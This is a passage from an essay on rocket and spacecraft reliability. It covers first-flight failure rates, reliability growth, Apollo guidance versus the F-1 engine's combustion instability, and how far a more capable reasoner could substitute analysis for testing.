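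Most of the new margin is at the bottom of the rocket. HobbySpace (2005) explains that an extra pound on the last stage reduces payload by a pound, while one on the first stage sometimes reduces it by only a tenth of a pound. The engineer Arthur Schnitt used this to argue for large, simple rockets with rather low efficiency. Engineers can therefore overbuild a booster somewhat if they accept a larger rocket for the same payload. They have much less freedom with the Mars probe on top, where every added kilogram of structure displaces a kilogram of instruments or fuel. Staging also adds events that must go right, such as separating the stages and starting another engine in flight.

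### A thousand parts that must all work

Machines with many essential parts are unforgiving for another reason. If a machine works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. Robert Lusser derived this rule when he analysed the V-1, a German missile of the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand recount that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts.

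If a machine has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each has a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that the machine works is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or only 37%. Raising that to 99% requires cutting each part's failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

It is very hard to show by testing that a part is this good. Engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses. A common type of screw may have a record like that from ordinary use, but a new valve for a Mars probe won't. The target is hard to reach even when tests are cheap and fast. Software and chip engineers can feed huge numbers of random inputs into a design and compare the results with a model, but *Five Nine Problems*, an essay on digital engineering, describes reaching 99.999% this way as onerous, if possible at all.

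Engineers can partly solve the problem by fitting spares. If either of two parts can do the job and each works 99.9% of the time, both fail only once in a million uses. A thousand such pairs would all work 99.9% of the time. But spares add mass, and the calculation again assumes that failures are independent. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page from an engineering software company, explains that a shared cause of failure makes a redundant system less reliable than the formula predicts. A design mistake is a shared cause, because every copy contains it. A second identical valve protects a probe if the first has a burr, but it doesn't help if the designer misunderstood how valves behave in the cold.

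### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude that low error tolerance makes experience more valuable, because a small surprise can destroy the machine. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, a paper from the early decades of missile development, makes a similar argument. Laboratory tests could measure a missile's reliability if it met only one or two kinds of stress, but a real missile meets many at once. Ten kinds of stress at three levels each can combine in 59,049 ways, more than any laboratory will test. The paper therefore recommends learning a missile's reliability from test flights.

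This conclusion depends on the missile's thin margin. If the missile were three times as strong as it needed to be, most of the untried combinations would do no harm. Poor feedback adds to the risk when ground tests fail to show which combinations are dangerous.

Others conclude that low error tolerance makes careful thought more valuable, because it makes trials more expensive. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software with space probes. Software engineers experiment constantly and fix whatever is most broken. Probe engineers spend a long time getting the design exactly right, pack in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose equipment they can control from Earth to try ideas they have later.

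Some fields are unforgiving of errors mainly because failures are expensive and hard to repair. If a month of analysis would lower the chance of failure by one percentage point, it is worth $100 when a failure costs $10,000 and $10 million when a failure costs $1 billion.

Both conclusions can be true of the same probe. Margin determines how accurate the engineers' knowledge has to be, and the cost of failure determines how much they should pay to get it before launch. Neither determines whether they can get it by thinking alone. If a valve must open within 2% of a certain pressure and the best calculation is accurate only to 10%, the engineers have to measure the valve, however expensive a failed mission would be. If the calculation is accurate to 0.1%, measuring the valve mainly checks that the factory made it correctly. A more intelligent designer could probably improve on the 10%, but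 might still need new data to get below 2%.

The contrast with software is also weaker evidence for pure thought than it first seems, because probe engineers put much of their extra care into testing. For launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft, NASA's standard practice is to build a separate copy of the structure and load it to the full design limit, including the safety factor. For other spacecraft, engineers may instead test the structure that will fly, at lower loads. They then don't need to build a copy, but they must design the metal with a safety factor of 1.25 against permanent bending instead of 1.0. When a launch is expensive, engineers therefore have reason to run more cheap tests on the ground as well as to think harder.

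AI would reduce the effort that analysis takes. In fields where a failed attempt is expensive, designers would then have good reason to replace some ground tests with analysis, wherever the analysis is accurate enough. Software developers would have much less reason to avoid trials, since an AI can run the program and see what happens.

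## How often do new rockets work the first time?

About half of all-new rockets fail on their first flight. Companies that have flown other rockets do much better than newcomers, which looks like strong evidence that experience is the limit. Even a rocket that works on its first launch has been through trials, though, because its builders have already fired the engines on test stands and put the structure under load on the ground.

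### Three counts

*First flight facts*, a 2006 article in the online spaceflight magazine The Space Review, covers the 29 new rockets that first flew anywhere in the world between January 1980 and March 2002. A rocket counts as new if it was not derived directly from an existing one, even if the two share some parts. A flight counts as a failure if it doesn't do its job, which includes leaving a satellite in a poor orbit. Of the 29 first flights, 14 (48%) failed. The failure rate was 33% for experienced companies and 73% for novices, compared with 6% for all of the about 2,500 launches since 1980.

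These percentages come from very few flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, appears to have used the same flights in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). The guide gives eight failures in 11 flights for novices and five in 18 for experienced builders, whereas The Space Review's 33% implies six in 18. The FAA probably left out one failure because it counts only those that might have endangered people on the ground. If experience made no difference and the 14 failures fell at random among the 29 flights, novices would have eight or more of them about one time in 22. So the gap is probably real, but these flights are too few to show how large it is.

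NASA analysts found a much lower failure rate for experienced builders. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers the first and second flights of new US rockets from 1980 to 2017, and includes only builders with at least five successful launches. Of those 151 flights, 15 (10%) failed.

The most recent of the three counts is Slingshot Aerospace's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, written after the German rocket Spectrum fell into the sea off Norway in March 2025. It uses the company's Seradata launch database and covers new rockets since 2010.

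| Count | Builders | What counts as new | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review, 1980–2002 | All, worldwide | Rockets not directly derived from another | 14 of 29 first flights |
| Cross and Vesely, 1980–2017 | Experienced, US | The same, plus significantly changed versions of existing rockets | 15 of 151 first and second flights |
| Slingshot Aerospace, 2010–2025 | All, worldwide | Mostly new models | 18 of 40 first flights, then 7 of 26 second flights |

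Later first flights went somewhat better. Australia's Eris lost thrust after 14 seconds in July 2025, according to Kulu's (2025) industry survey, *Small Launchers*. But two Chinese rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit that December, according to *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025* (2025). Eight more new rockets flew between January and November 2026, not counting new versions of existing ones, and two failed. Chinese companies that had already put smaller rockets into orbit built both of the rockets that failed. The only newcomer among the builders, India's Skyroot Aerospace, succeeded on its first attempt.

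### What counts as a new rocket

NASA's 10% is far below The Space Review's 33% mainly because of those changed versions. Cross and Vesely's list includes nine versions of the Atlas V and nine of the Delta IV, many of which differ only in details such as the number of strap-on boosters. A new version reuses engines, guidance, a factory and a launch crew that have already worked together.

Whether a launch counts as a first flight depends on the definition. On 15 November 2026, a Vulcan rocket carrying Amazon satellites failed ten minutes after liftoff. Its builder was United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. *Rocket from Boeing-Lockheed firm fails mid-flight, destroys payload of Amazon satellites* (Roulette, 2026) reports that ULA had claimed a perfect record since its founding in 2006. Under The Space Review's definition, this would be the fifth flight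 of a rocket whose first flight succeeded, but under NASA's it was a failed first flight by a very experienced builder, because no Vulcan had flown in that configuration before.

NASA also had a stricter definition of experience than the FAA's 2005 guide, which required only one earlier rocket with a failure rate of a third or less. Including second flights probably didn't lower NASA's figure, since The Space Review found that experienced companies failed slightly more often on the second flight (38%) than on the first.

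### Reliability growth

Reliability growth is the fall in failure rate as flights or tests reveal defects and engineers correct them. Cross and Vesely estimated it for an imaginary two-stage rocket from an experienced builder. They took the failure rate of each kind of part on early flights, such as 2% for an upper-stage engine, and combined the rates according to how many of each part the rocket had. This gave a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight. The estimate then falls with each success:

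| Successful flights so far | Estimated chance that the next flight fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.3% |

The estimated chance of failure is roughly 13.4% divided by one more than the number of successful flights. A standard statistical update gives this result if the starting estimate carries about as much weight as a single flight. The table therefore shows how far to trust a rocket that hasn't failed yet. Part of the fall in the estimate has nothing to do with repairs, because a rocket with ten successes may have been good from the start rather than improved.

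In Slingshot Aerospace's list, the failure rate falls from 45% on first flights to 27% on second flights and 6% on third flights. Some builders gave up after a failure, however, which removes weak rockets from the later figures. Following the same rockets from one flight to the next avoids most of that problem. Of the 26 rockets that flew at least twice, 13 failed on the first flight and seven on the second. Eight of the 13 that failed at first succeeded on the next attempt. The numbers are small and luck played a part, but these results are what one would expect if engineers learned a great deal from a single flight.

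Rockets as a whole have improved much less than individual models. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) examines 795 US launches from 1980 to 2015. In 52 of them, the rocket damaged its payload or didn't deliver it properly. Failures from bad design and from bad workmanship both continued at a fairly steady rate over that period. The paper attributes this to the mix of rockets and to builders repeatedly changing them, which keeps introducing new defects. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the worldwide failure rate at over 5% per launch, with no significant improvement in fifty years.

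The failure rate was lower in the first eleven months of 2026, when eight of 276 orbital launches failed, or 2.9%. SpaceX's Falcon rockets made 126 of those launches without a failure, so the rate for all other rockets was 5.3%, or eight in 150.

First flights haven't become much safer either. In *Our rockets always blow up*, Day (2006) reviewed the first orbital attempt of every rocket family since Sputnik and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44%. The rate since 2010 is similar, at 45%. This is some evidence against the idea that the written record can replace trials, because the record grew enormously over those decades. It isn't decisive, because governments made most of the early attempts, whereas many recent ones came from start-ups. That shift may have kept the failure rate up even as the available knowledge improved.

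### Why the calculations were too optimistic

Engineers usually calculate a rocket's risk by breaking it into parts, giving each part a failure rate and combining the rates. Cross and Vesely say that models built this way have badly underestimated failures on early flights. The models typically describe a mature rocket, one that has had many of its defects removed through testing and flying. They leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation and unexpected flight conditions. They also don't account for mistakes that affect several parts at once, which tests of the whole rocket might have revealed. A rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once mature.

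Even experience with a particular rocket didn't always correct the models. Studies made a dozen years after the space shuttle's first launch, and after the loss of Challenger, still gave failure probabilities several times too low, according to *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding.

This is stronger evidence against one kind of calculation than against reasoning in general. Cross and Vesely used the records of other rockets to make a better forecast without launching anything. But estimating that a rocket has a 13% chance of failing is much easier than identifying which valve will cause the failure.

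Cross and Vesely's method also lets careful preparation substitute for flights. If a builder found and corrected every hidden defect before the first launch, the method would give that launch a 1.3% chance of failure, the same as a launch that followed ten successes. This figure assumes perfect preparation, which they don't show anyone has achieved. In their worked example, credit for parts that have already flown on other rockets lowers the estimated chance of failure from 13.4% to about 9%. They give no credit for the new engine, nose cone or avionics.

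### Is inexperience the cause?

New rocket builders fail more often than experienced ones, but that doesn't prove that inexperience is the cause. Builders count as experienced only if they have already succeeded, which excludes companies that were bad at building rockets. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if nobody learned from launches.

Failure rates also differ among newcomers. In an example from the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from August 2025, new operators failed on 19 of 67 first and second flights of new rockets. The FAA split the flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. One group failed on 10 of 14 flights, and the other two failed on 4 of 27 and 5 of 26, or 17% combined. The guidance doesn't identify the groups, but the worst is probably the one where both the builder and the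 engine were new. The other two did better than The Space Review's experienced companies, although the FAA defines failure more narrowly.

The FAA notes that builders who plan to fail early and learn from it have more first-flight failures than those who try to remove every weakness before launch. SpaceX took the first approach with Starship, the largest rocket ever built, despite its long experience with Falcon. The first full-scale flight failed in 2023, and Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, on its fourteenth flight, according to WSVN's *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion*. SpaceX had deliberately kept many of the earlier flights just short of orbit. Starship's early failures therefore partly reflect SpaceX's choice to test in flight what another builder might have tested on the ground.

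Money may help a new rocket work the first time, but it clearly isn't enough. Kulu records that Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion and abandoned its first rocket after one unsuccessful flight. ABL Space raised about $461 million, lost one rocket in flight and a second in a ground test, and turned to making missiles.

Some newcomers succeeded on their first launch. Slingshot Aerospace lists Tianlong-2 and Gravity-1, both from young Chinese companies, and Blue Origin's New Glenn. Europe's Ariane 6, Japan's H3 and India's SSLV all failed on their first flights, although their builders are among the most experienced in the world.

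But a first success often depends on earlier flights of a related rocket or its parts. New Glenn's engines, for instance, had already flown on Vulcan. Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn't the whole story*, found that more than a third of Day's 25 successes were derived from missiles or from rockets that had already flown. The Atlas B reached orbit on its first attempt, for example, but its parent, the Atlas A missile, had needed three tries to fly successfully. Hill's count is probably too low, because Titan 2, Rockot, Shtil and Start-1 also began as missiles. Including them raises the share to just over half.

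A more basic limitation of the launch record in the dispute about AI is that human engineers designed all of these rockets. The figures compare builders with different amounts of experience but roughly the same intelligence, so they can't show how much a far more intelligent builder would gain from the same experience.

### Mistakes that a better reasoner might avoid

The causes of launch failures give some idea of what greater intelligence could do. Williams and colleagues reviewed more than fifty failures and other serious incidents involving rockets, spacecraft and ground equipment. They traced 87% of the root causes to people and less than 9% to hardware. The random failure of a part was the sole root cause in only one case.

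One example is a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999 because somebody had entered a zero instead of a one in an exponent in the flight software. The people who checked the software didn't understand it well enough to notice, and the tests used default values instead of the actual flight values. Staff at the launch site saw something odd but didn't pursue it. A more careful reasoner could have caught the mistake at a desk, without new data about rockets.

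Other human causes of failure are harder to prevent by thinking alone. Too little testing, of parts or of whole systems, accounts for 28% of the root causes, about twice the share of engineering errors. The obvious remedy is more testing on the ground. By analysis, a more intelligent designer might have found some of the defects that testing would have caught, but we can't tell how many from the percentages.

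The 87% also needs some caution. Two of the three authors identified the causes by their own judgement after the event, when it is easy to see what somebody should have done. The paper also quotes NASA's definition of a root cause as an organizational factor, which made it likely that people would get most of the blame.

Go and colleagues divided the 52 failures differently, by what investigators recommended afterwards. The recommendation was to change a procedure in about 48% of cases and to change the design in another 35%. The procedural failures followed errors in manufacturing, assembly, inspection, repair or software. Preventing many of these errors takes no new science, but a reasoner would have to check the work in the factory as well as the drawings. In some of the design failures, engineers didn't understand the vibration, heat or airflow the rocket would meet. Better analysis might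 have predicted some of these conditions, while others might have required a measurement.

### The 299 flights

Flight experience has its own limit, because proving that a rocket is reliable takes a very long time. To show from flights alone, with 95% confidence, that a rocket works at least 99% of the time, a builder needs 299 flights without a failure. If the rocket's true reliability were exactly 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A single failure along the way raises the required number of flights to 473.

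A short run of successes is weak evidence that a rocket is reliable. According to the FAA's 2005 guide, a rocket that has flown eight times without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 18%, at a confidence level of only 80%.

At their 2026 pace, the Falcon rockets would make 299 flights in a little over two years. Electron, a small rocket that flew 19 times in the first eleven months of 2026, would take more than fourteen years. Most new rockets fly far less often, and each significant design change makes the earlier flights weaker evidence of the current version's reliability.

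Space agencies fly people on rockets before there have been enough flights to demonstrate high reliability. In April 2026, NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon on the second flight of its Space Launch System. One earlier success shows, at 95% confidence, only that a rocket works more than 5% of the time, so NASA had to rely mostly on analysis, ground tests, and engines and boosters with a long history on the space shuttle.

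## Why did guidance yield to calculation while engines needed testing?

NASA's Apollo programme allows a comparison that launch statistics don't, because engineers of similar ability worked on two hard problems against the same deadline. One was to steer a spacecraft to the Moon and back, and the other was to stop the F-1, the first-stage engine of the Saturn V moon rocket, from destroying itself as it burned. The first crew to go to the Moon needed only one small course correction on the way home, while the F-1 needed about 3,200 full-scale tests. Intelligence is unlikely to explain much of this difference, which probably comes mostly from the problems themselves and what each team already knew.

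### How Apollo found its way

NASA gave the guidance system to the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its technical director, Hoag (1976), in *The History of Apollo On-Board Guidance, Navigation, and Control*, describes a combination of gyroscopes, accelerometers, a sextant and a small digital computer. They worked in a loop:

1. Gyroscopes kept a platform pointing in a fixed direction while the spacecraft turned around it. Accelerometers on the platform measured how hard the engine was pushing, and which way.
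2. The computer added up these measurements to update its estimate of velocity and position. Accelerometers don't register gravity, which pulls equally on them and on the spacecraft, so the computer worked out gravity from the estimated position and added it in.
3. An astronaut took sightings through the sextant. About twice a day, sightings of stars corrected the slow drift of the gyroscopes. Angles between a star and a landmark or horizon on the Earth or Moon corrected the estimate of position.
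4. The computer used the known gravity of the Earth and Moon to predict where the spacecraft would go if the engine stayed off.
5. If the predicted path missed the target, the computer worked out what change in velocity would fix it. The engine fired, the accelerometers measured the result, and the loop began again.

Richard Battin, an engineer at the laboratory, devised the method for combining each new sighting with the computer's existing estimate. Suppose the estimated position has a typical error of 10 km, and a sighting with a typical error of 5 km puts the spacecraft 6 km to one side. The best new estimate is 4.8 km towards the sighting, because the sighting is more accurate. Its typical error is about 4.5 km, lower than that of either the old estimate or the sighting. Further sightings reduce the error again, as long as their errors are independent.

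Because the loop repeats, no single step has to be very accurate. If gravity didn't change the error, a spacecraft that left the Moon on a 60-hour trip home with a sideways error of 1 m/s would miss its target by 216 km. If navigators notice the error after five hours, when the spacecraft is only 18 km off course, a push of about 1.1 m/s will bring it back. Even if that push is wrong by 5%, the miss shrinks to about 11 km, and a later correction can remove most of that. The accelerometers measured what the engine delivered, so the designers didn't have to predict its exact thrust.

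The physics was also simple and well measured. Once the engine stops, almost nothing affects a spacecraft's path except gravity, and astronomers had been predicting the motions of planets from the same law since Newton. A computer on the ground could therefore give the flight program nearly the same numbers it would receive in space. The laboratory built an all-digital simulator and another that connected a real flight computer to realistic cockpits. Don Eyles, who programmed part of the landing, recalls that engineers sometimes restarted the computer at random moments during a simulated flight, almost hoping to find another bug.

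Astronauts could also rehearse their part, which depended on calculation apart from a small piece of tacit knowledge. The sunlit Earth has no sharp edge seen from space, because its atmosphere scatters so much light. So before each mission, the navigator practised on a simulator until they could pick out the same point in the blur to within a few kilometres.

On Apollo 8 in December 1968, Jim Lovell took more than 200 sightings on the way to the Moon. The computer used them to predict how close the spacecraft would come to the far side, and the prediction was within 2.5 km of the distance later reconstructed from radio tracking. The burn that sent the crew home needed a single correction of 1.5 m/s. By then NASA had given part of the navigation work to trackers on the ground, but Hoag says that Lovell's sightings alone would have got the crew home safely.

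### What the guidance team inherited

The laboratory had years of practice before Apollo. In 1953, a system built by its director, Charles Stark Draper, flew an aeroplane from near Boston to within nine miles of an airstrip in Los Angeles, according to MIT Technology Review (2009). The laboratory then worked on missiles, and in an oral history for NASA, Battin (2000) recalls a guidance method from the mid-1950s that flew on Thor and Polaris. The laboratory learned from this method which calculations a vehicle has to make on board.

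Polaris was especially useful because it had to find its target from a submarine without outside signals. The designers of Apollo's gyroscope platform borrowed heavily from it, and the engineer who had designed the Polaris computer also designed Apollo's. Hoag writes that the idea of a space sextant came from a study the laboratory began in 1957 for a probe that would photograph Mars and bring the picture back to Earth, though the probe never flew.

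The Apollo guidance system flew on five missions before Apollo 8, four of them without a crew. MIT also spent about 2,000 person-years on the hardware and, by the first landing, another 1,400 on the software. Engineers stress-tested every part that went into the computers.

Apollo's route nearly fits claim (b), that existing records are enough, because nobody had to fly practice trips to learn how gravity would bend the path. The complete guidance system fits claim (c) better, that success takes new trials but far fewer of them.

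### What still went wrong

Most of the surprises in flight came from other hardware that the guidance system had to work with. On the system's first flight, in August 1966, the capsule landed about 350 km short of its target. The computer had tracked its position well, and its estimate of the landing point was within 18 km of where the Navy reported picking up the capsule. But engineers had overestimated how much lift the capsule would generate. The computer correctly commanded full upward lift, but feedback couldn't correct the error because the capsule couldn't produce enough lift to reach the target.

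On the first flight of the lunar module, in January 1968, the computer shut the engine down almost as soon as it started. Thrust had built up more slowly than the program allowed because of a change in how the engine was pressurized, which the program didn't take into account.

The best-known problem came during the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969, when the computer raised five alarms. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA written two weeks later, traces them to a radar that the crew needed only for meeting the other spacecraft afterwards. The checklist put its switch in a position that sent meaningless pulses to the computer, up to 6,400 a second for each of two angles. The computer took 11.72 millionths of a second to handle each pulse:

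2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 = 0.15 seconds lost in every second

The programmers had left a margin of about 10%, which was too small for a loss of 15%, or even for the loss of about 13% that Eyles gives based on later tests. New jobs arrived before the computer had finished the old ones, until it ran out of places to store them. It then restarted, cleared the backlog and resumed only the essential jobs. According to an MIT account in the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal, the system worked as designed and saved the landing.

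A better simulation would have revealed the overload beforehand. According to the letter, some people knew how the radar connected to the computer and many others knew what a 15% loss would do, but the two groups never discussed it. Eyles adds that testers had noticed and documented the electrical fault in an earlier lunar module, but that nobody corrected it. This is good evidence for those who expect a lot from intelligence, because a reasoner that had read every test report and understood the software could have predicted the alarms without any new trial.

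Rehearsal helped the people on the ground respond. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes a simulated landing on 5 July in which a NASA supervisor deliberately triggered one of these alarms. The controllers couldn't work out what it meant and aborted. They had to spend four more hours the next day training for computer alarms.

Another fault supports the opposite conclusion. The lunar module's engine responded to its throttle after a short delay, which the official document gave as 0.3 seconds. Eyles programmed the computer to allow for only 0.2 seconds because that seemed to be enough in simulations. After Apollo 12, engineers noticed that the thrust had swung by about 25% near the end of both landings. The engine's makers had improved it without anyone updating the document, and the real delay was about 0.075 seconds.

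According to an analysis by Eyles's colleague Allan Klumpp, the throttle was barely stable at 0.2 seconds and would have been unstable at 0.3. Eyles concludes that following the document would have forced Apollo 11 to abandon its landing, and invites somebody without a personal stake to check this. If the analysis is right, a more careful programmer following the same document would have done worse. Nobody could have worked out the correct figure, 0.075, from a document that gave 0.3. Somebody had to measure the engine or find a record of its improvement.

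Software could at least be fixed during a flight, while an engine with the wrong pattern of holes could not be changed after launch. A few hours before the Apollo 14 landing, a faulty button began sending the computer false signals to abort. Eyles wrote a workaround, engineers tested it on the simulators, and the crew typed it in during the descent.

### An engine that theory couldn't predict

The F-1 burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen every second in a chamber a metre across, at 77 times atmospheric pressure. The propellants entered through the injector, a metal plate full of small holes. Jets from these holes collided and broke up into droplets, which evaporated and burned.

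Combustion instability happens when a pressure wave in the chamber causes extra burning at moments when the pressure is already high, which strengthens the wave. The wave does this by changing how fast the droplets evaporate and mix. In the F-1, the waves usually spun around the chamber, about 450 to 540 times a second. HistoryNet describes a test on 28 June 1962 in which the engine destroyed itself in a quarter of a second. A wave could circle the chamber more than a hundred times in that interval, but it was too short for any controller of the period to do much about it.

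According to Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, theory was of limited help because the sprays, droplets, turbulence, chemistry and sound waves all affect one another, over very different distances and times. Engineers got ideas about what to try from small research engines, including one with transparent walls, but these couldn't reproduce the F-1 exactly.

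Experience with earlier engines didn't transfer well either. The F-1's first injectors were based on those of the E-1, an engine with at most a fifth of the F-1's thrust. In 20 of 44 tests in 1959 and 1960, the engine became violently unstable without provocation. A ring around the edge of the injector had stabilized the E-1. On the F-1, the ring reduced efficiency and worked only in combination with baffles, metal walls that divide the injector's face into compartments.

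In October 1962, engineers began an all-out effort called Project First, which accounted for about 2,000 of the 3,200 full-scale tests. They tried 14 basic injector patterns and 15 baffle arrangements. An instability might not appear for many firings, so to compare designs they set off a bomb inside the running engine and timed how long the engine took to settle. The charge weighed less than a gram, but it changed the pressure by about as much as the chamber's average pressure.

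The bombs made each test much more informative. One design ran for 11,040 seconds (just over three hours) without becoming unstable on its own, but it didn't reliably recover from a bomb. Without the bombs, the engineers might have thought they had solved the problem.

One set of tests enlarged the fuel holes in an injector with baffles while keeping the total flow of fuel the same:

| Diameter of fuel holes | Speed of fuel | Average time to settle after a bomb |
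|---|---|---|
| 4.04 mm | 46.2 m/s | Did not settle |
| 7.14 mm | 16.0 m/s | 0.42 s |
| 8.89 mm | 11.2 m/s | 0.20 s |

The individual times varied widely, but the trend was clear. Larger holes slowed the fuel and produced bigger droplets, which burned further from the injector. Research at Princeton had suggested that the area near the injector was the most sensitive, so theory helped explain the improvement. But it didn't give engineers the right hole size, and a similar change failed to stabilize an injector without baffles.

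Over 90% of the tests in Project First used one family of injector patterns with the same baffle size, so most of the work went into refining and proving a promising design. A more intelligent designer might have reached that design sooner, or chosen the holes with fewer firings. But even in 1993, Oefelein and Yang thought that data from full-scale tests were the largest and most reliable source of information for designing better combustion chambers. They compiled the F-1 data partly to preserve that experience, so that a later designer can start with the results of 3,200 tests.

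The cure lasted. NASA says that 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any combustion instability.

### When the machine differs from the drawing

Even a perfect theory of combustion would describe the engine as designed, and the engine as built may differ. In *Current Launch Vehicle Practice and Data Base Assessment*, a report for the US Air Force, Fragola and Booth (1989) put the reliability of launch vehicles at roughly 92%, with most failures coming from propulsion. They suggested that the main barrier to much higher reliability may be the remaining variation between supposedly identical units. Short production runs make this variation harder to control because each unit is closer to a prototype, so the maker may need to do a lot of testing after production.

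A propellant tank can fail even when the stress in its wall is easy to calculate. For a simple cylinder, the average stress is the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness, which is far easier to calculate than combustion. Yet in January 2026, a first-stage tank for Rocket Lab's new Neutron rocket ruptured in a ground test. Spaceflight Now's *Rocket Lab* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first launch to the last quarter of the year, and warned in August that its chance of flying in 2026 was shrinking. A pressure test checks the design and the workmanship together, because a tank holds only if both are good enough.

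Other problems appear only when parts that work on their own are run together. On the Saturn V's second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise about five times a second. Engineers call this pogo, after the pogo stick. A slight rise in thrust squeezes the rocket's structure, which disturbs the propellant in the pipes. This changes the flow to the engines, and therefore the thrust. If the structure and the liquid in the pipes naturally vibrate at about the same rate, the shaking can grow with each cycle. The structure's natural rate changes as the tanks empty, so a rocket may shake badly for only a few seconds of its flight.

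Engineers already knew about pogo from missiles, but it still occurred in the Saturn V. They fixed it in the first stage by putting helium into the valves of the oxygen pipes, where the gas acted as a cushion. Once a flight had revealed the problem, calculation and ground tests of the fix were enough for NASA to put a crew on the next Saturn V. But pogo returned in the second stage, and on Apollo 13 it shut down an engine early.

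### Testing in pieces

Some complicated machines have worked the first time even though nobody could rehearse the whole operation. In 2012, a hovering rocket stage lowered NASA's Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables. Engineers couldn't practise the full landing on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker. After its launch in December 2021, the James Webb Space Telescope unfolded a sunshield the size of a tennis court and a mirror made of 18 segments, where no repair crew could reach it.

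Both missions depended on tests of their parts. Engineers tested Curiosity's parachute, radar and landing engines separately, then calculated how they would work together on Mars. They unfolded Webb's sunshield on the ground and found tears and loose fasteners while they could still fix them. These successes are therefore good evidence for claim (c). They also suggest that engineers can sometimes calculate how tested parts will work together, even though they can easily miss an interaction, as they did with pogo.

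### Flying to find the faults

SpaceX relies more on testing the whole rocket in flight. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times for three different reasons before it reached orbit in 2008 (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*).

On Starship's fourteenth flight, in September 2026, one of the upper stage's six engines failed during ascent. SpaceX still sent the stage into orbit but cut the mission from ten hours to three, according to WFIT's *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026). The fifteenth flight launched on 13 November, and about 22 and a half hours later mechanical arms on the launch tower caught a returning upper stage for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). The previous 14 upper stages had all ended up in the ocean, some by design and some by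 accident, according to The Tribune's *SpaceXs Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion*. The tower had already caught three boosters, but SpaceX had not yet tried to catch the upgraded booster.

This time the booster detected a problem with guidance, navigation and control, diverted to the sea, and was lost. Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026) quotes posts in which SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the engines had slightly underperformed and the booster had run short of fuel. His remedy was to make the engines more consistent and, before the booster turns back, shut them down about one second earlier. Although a shortfall this small is easy to correct once measured, it is hard to predict from a drawing.

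Musk also said that the loss wouldn't delay the programme, because newer designs had already made these vehicles outdated. That is a large part of why the method works. Losing a vehicle that the factory was going to replace anyway costs little beyond its materials and labour, and flying it may reveal faults that no ground test would. But the method is still expensive. SpaceX has put at least $15 billion of its own money into Starship, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*.

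### What makes a trial unnecessary

Calculation can most easily replace testing when a few known laws govern the outcome and someone has already measured the quantities in them. Gravity met both conditions for Apollo's route to the Moon. The lunar module's throttle also followed a simple law, but one of the numbers used in it was wrong. For the F-1's combustion chamber, engineers lacked a workable law and many of the measurements.

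Guidance also left more time to correct an error than an engine did. An error in Apollo's course took hours to become serious, which left time for another sighting and a small burn. A pressure wave went round the F-1's chamber in about two thousandths of a second, so the engine had to be built to damp the wave by itself. Feedback lets a designer succeed with an imperfect prediction, but only if the sensors detect the error in time and the machine has enough fuel, lift or thrust to respond.

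Where the outcome depends on workmanship, an accurate calculation is enough only if inspection can find the defects that matter.

For the imaginary Mars probe, a highly capable reasoner could therefore calculate most of the cruise from existing records and correct the remaining errors on the way. It would have much more reason to test the hardware before launch by firing the thrusters and pressurizing the tanks. A more intelligent reasoner could reduce the number of tests by finding contradictions between documents or inventing something as useful as the bombs in the F-1. It would still need an accurate figure for the engine's delay, and the one in the official document might be wrong.

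## What does experience consist of, and can it be passed on?

One part of experience is the habit of checking. An experienced engineer, given an official figure for an engine's throttle delay, might phone the maker to ask whether it is still right. Another part is knowledge of materials and past failures, such as how a rubber seal stiffens in the cold. Technicians also have physical skills, such as welding a joint by hand without leaving a flaw. Some experience belongs to an organization rather than to anyone in it, such as who is told when a supplier changes a part.

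An AI that learns from documents gets some of this and misses the rest. The table is a rough guide to how much reaches paper:

| Part of experience | Do people write it down? | Could they? | How else can a newcomer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about materials and failures | Often, though firms keep some secret | Yes, once somebody notices that the fact matters | Asking people or running tests |
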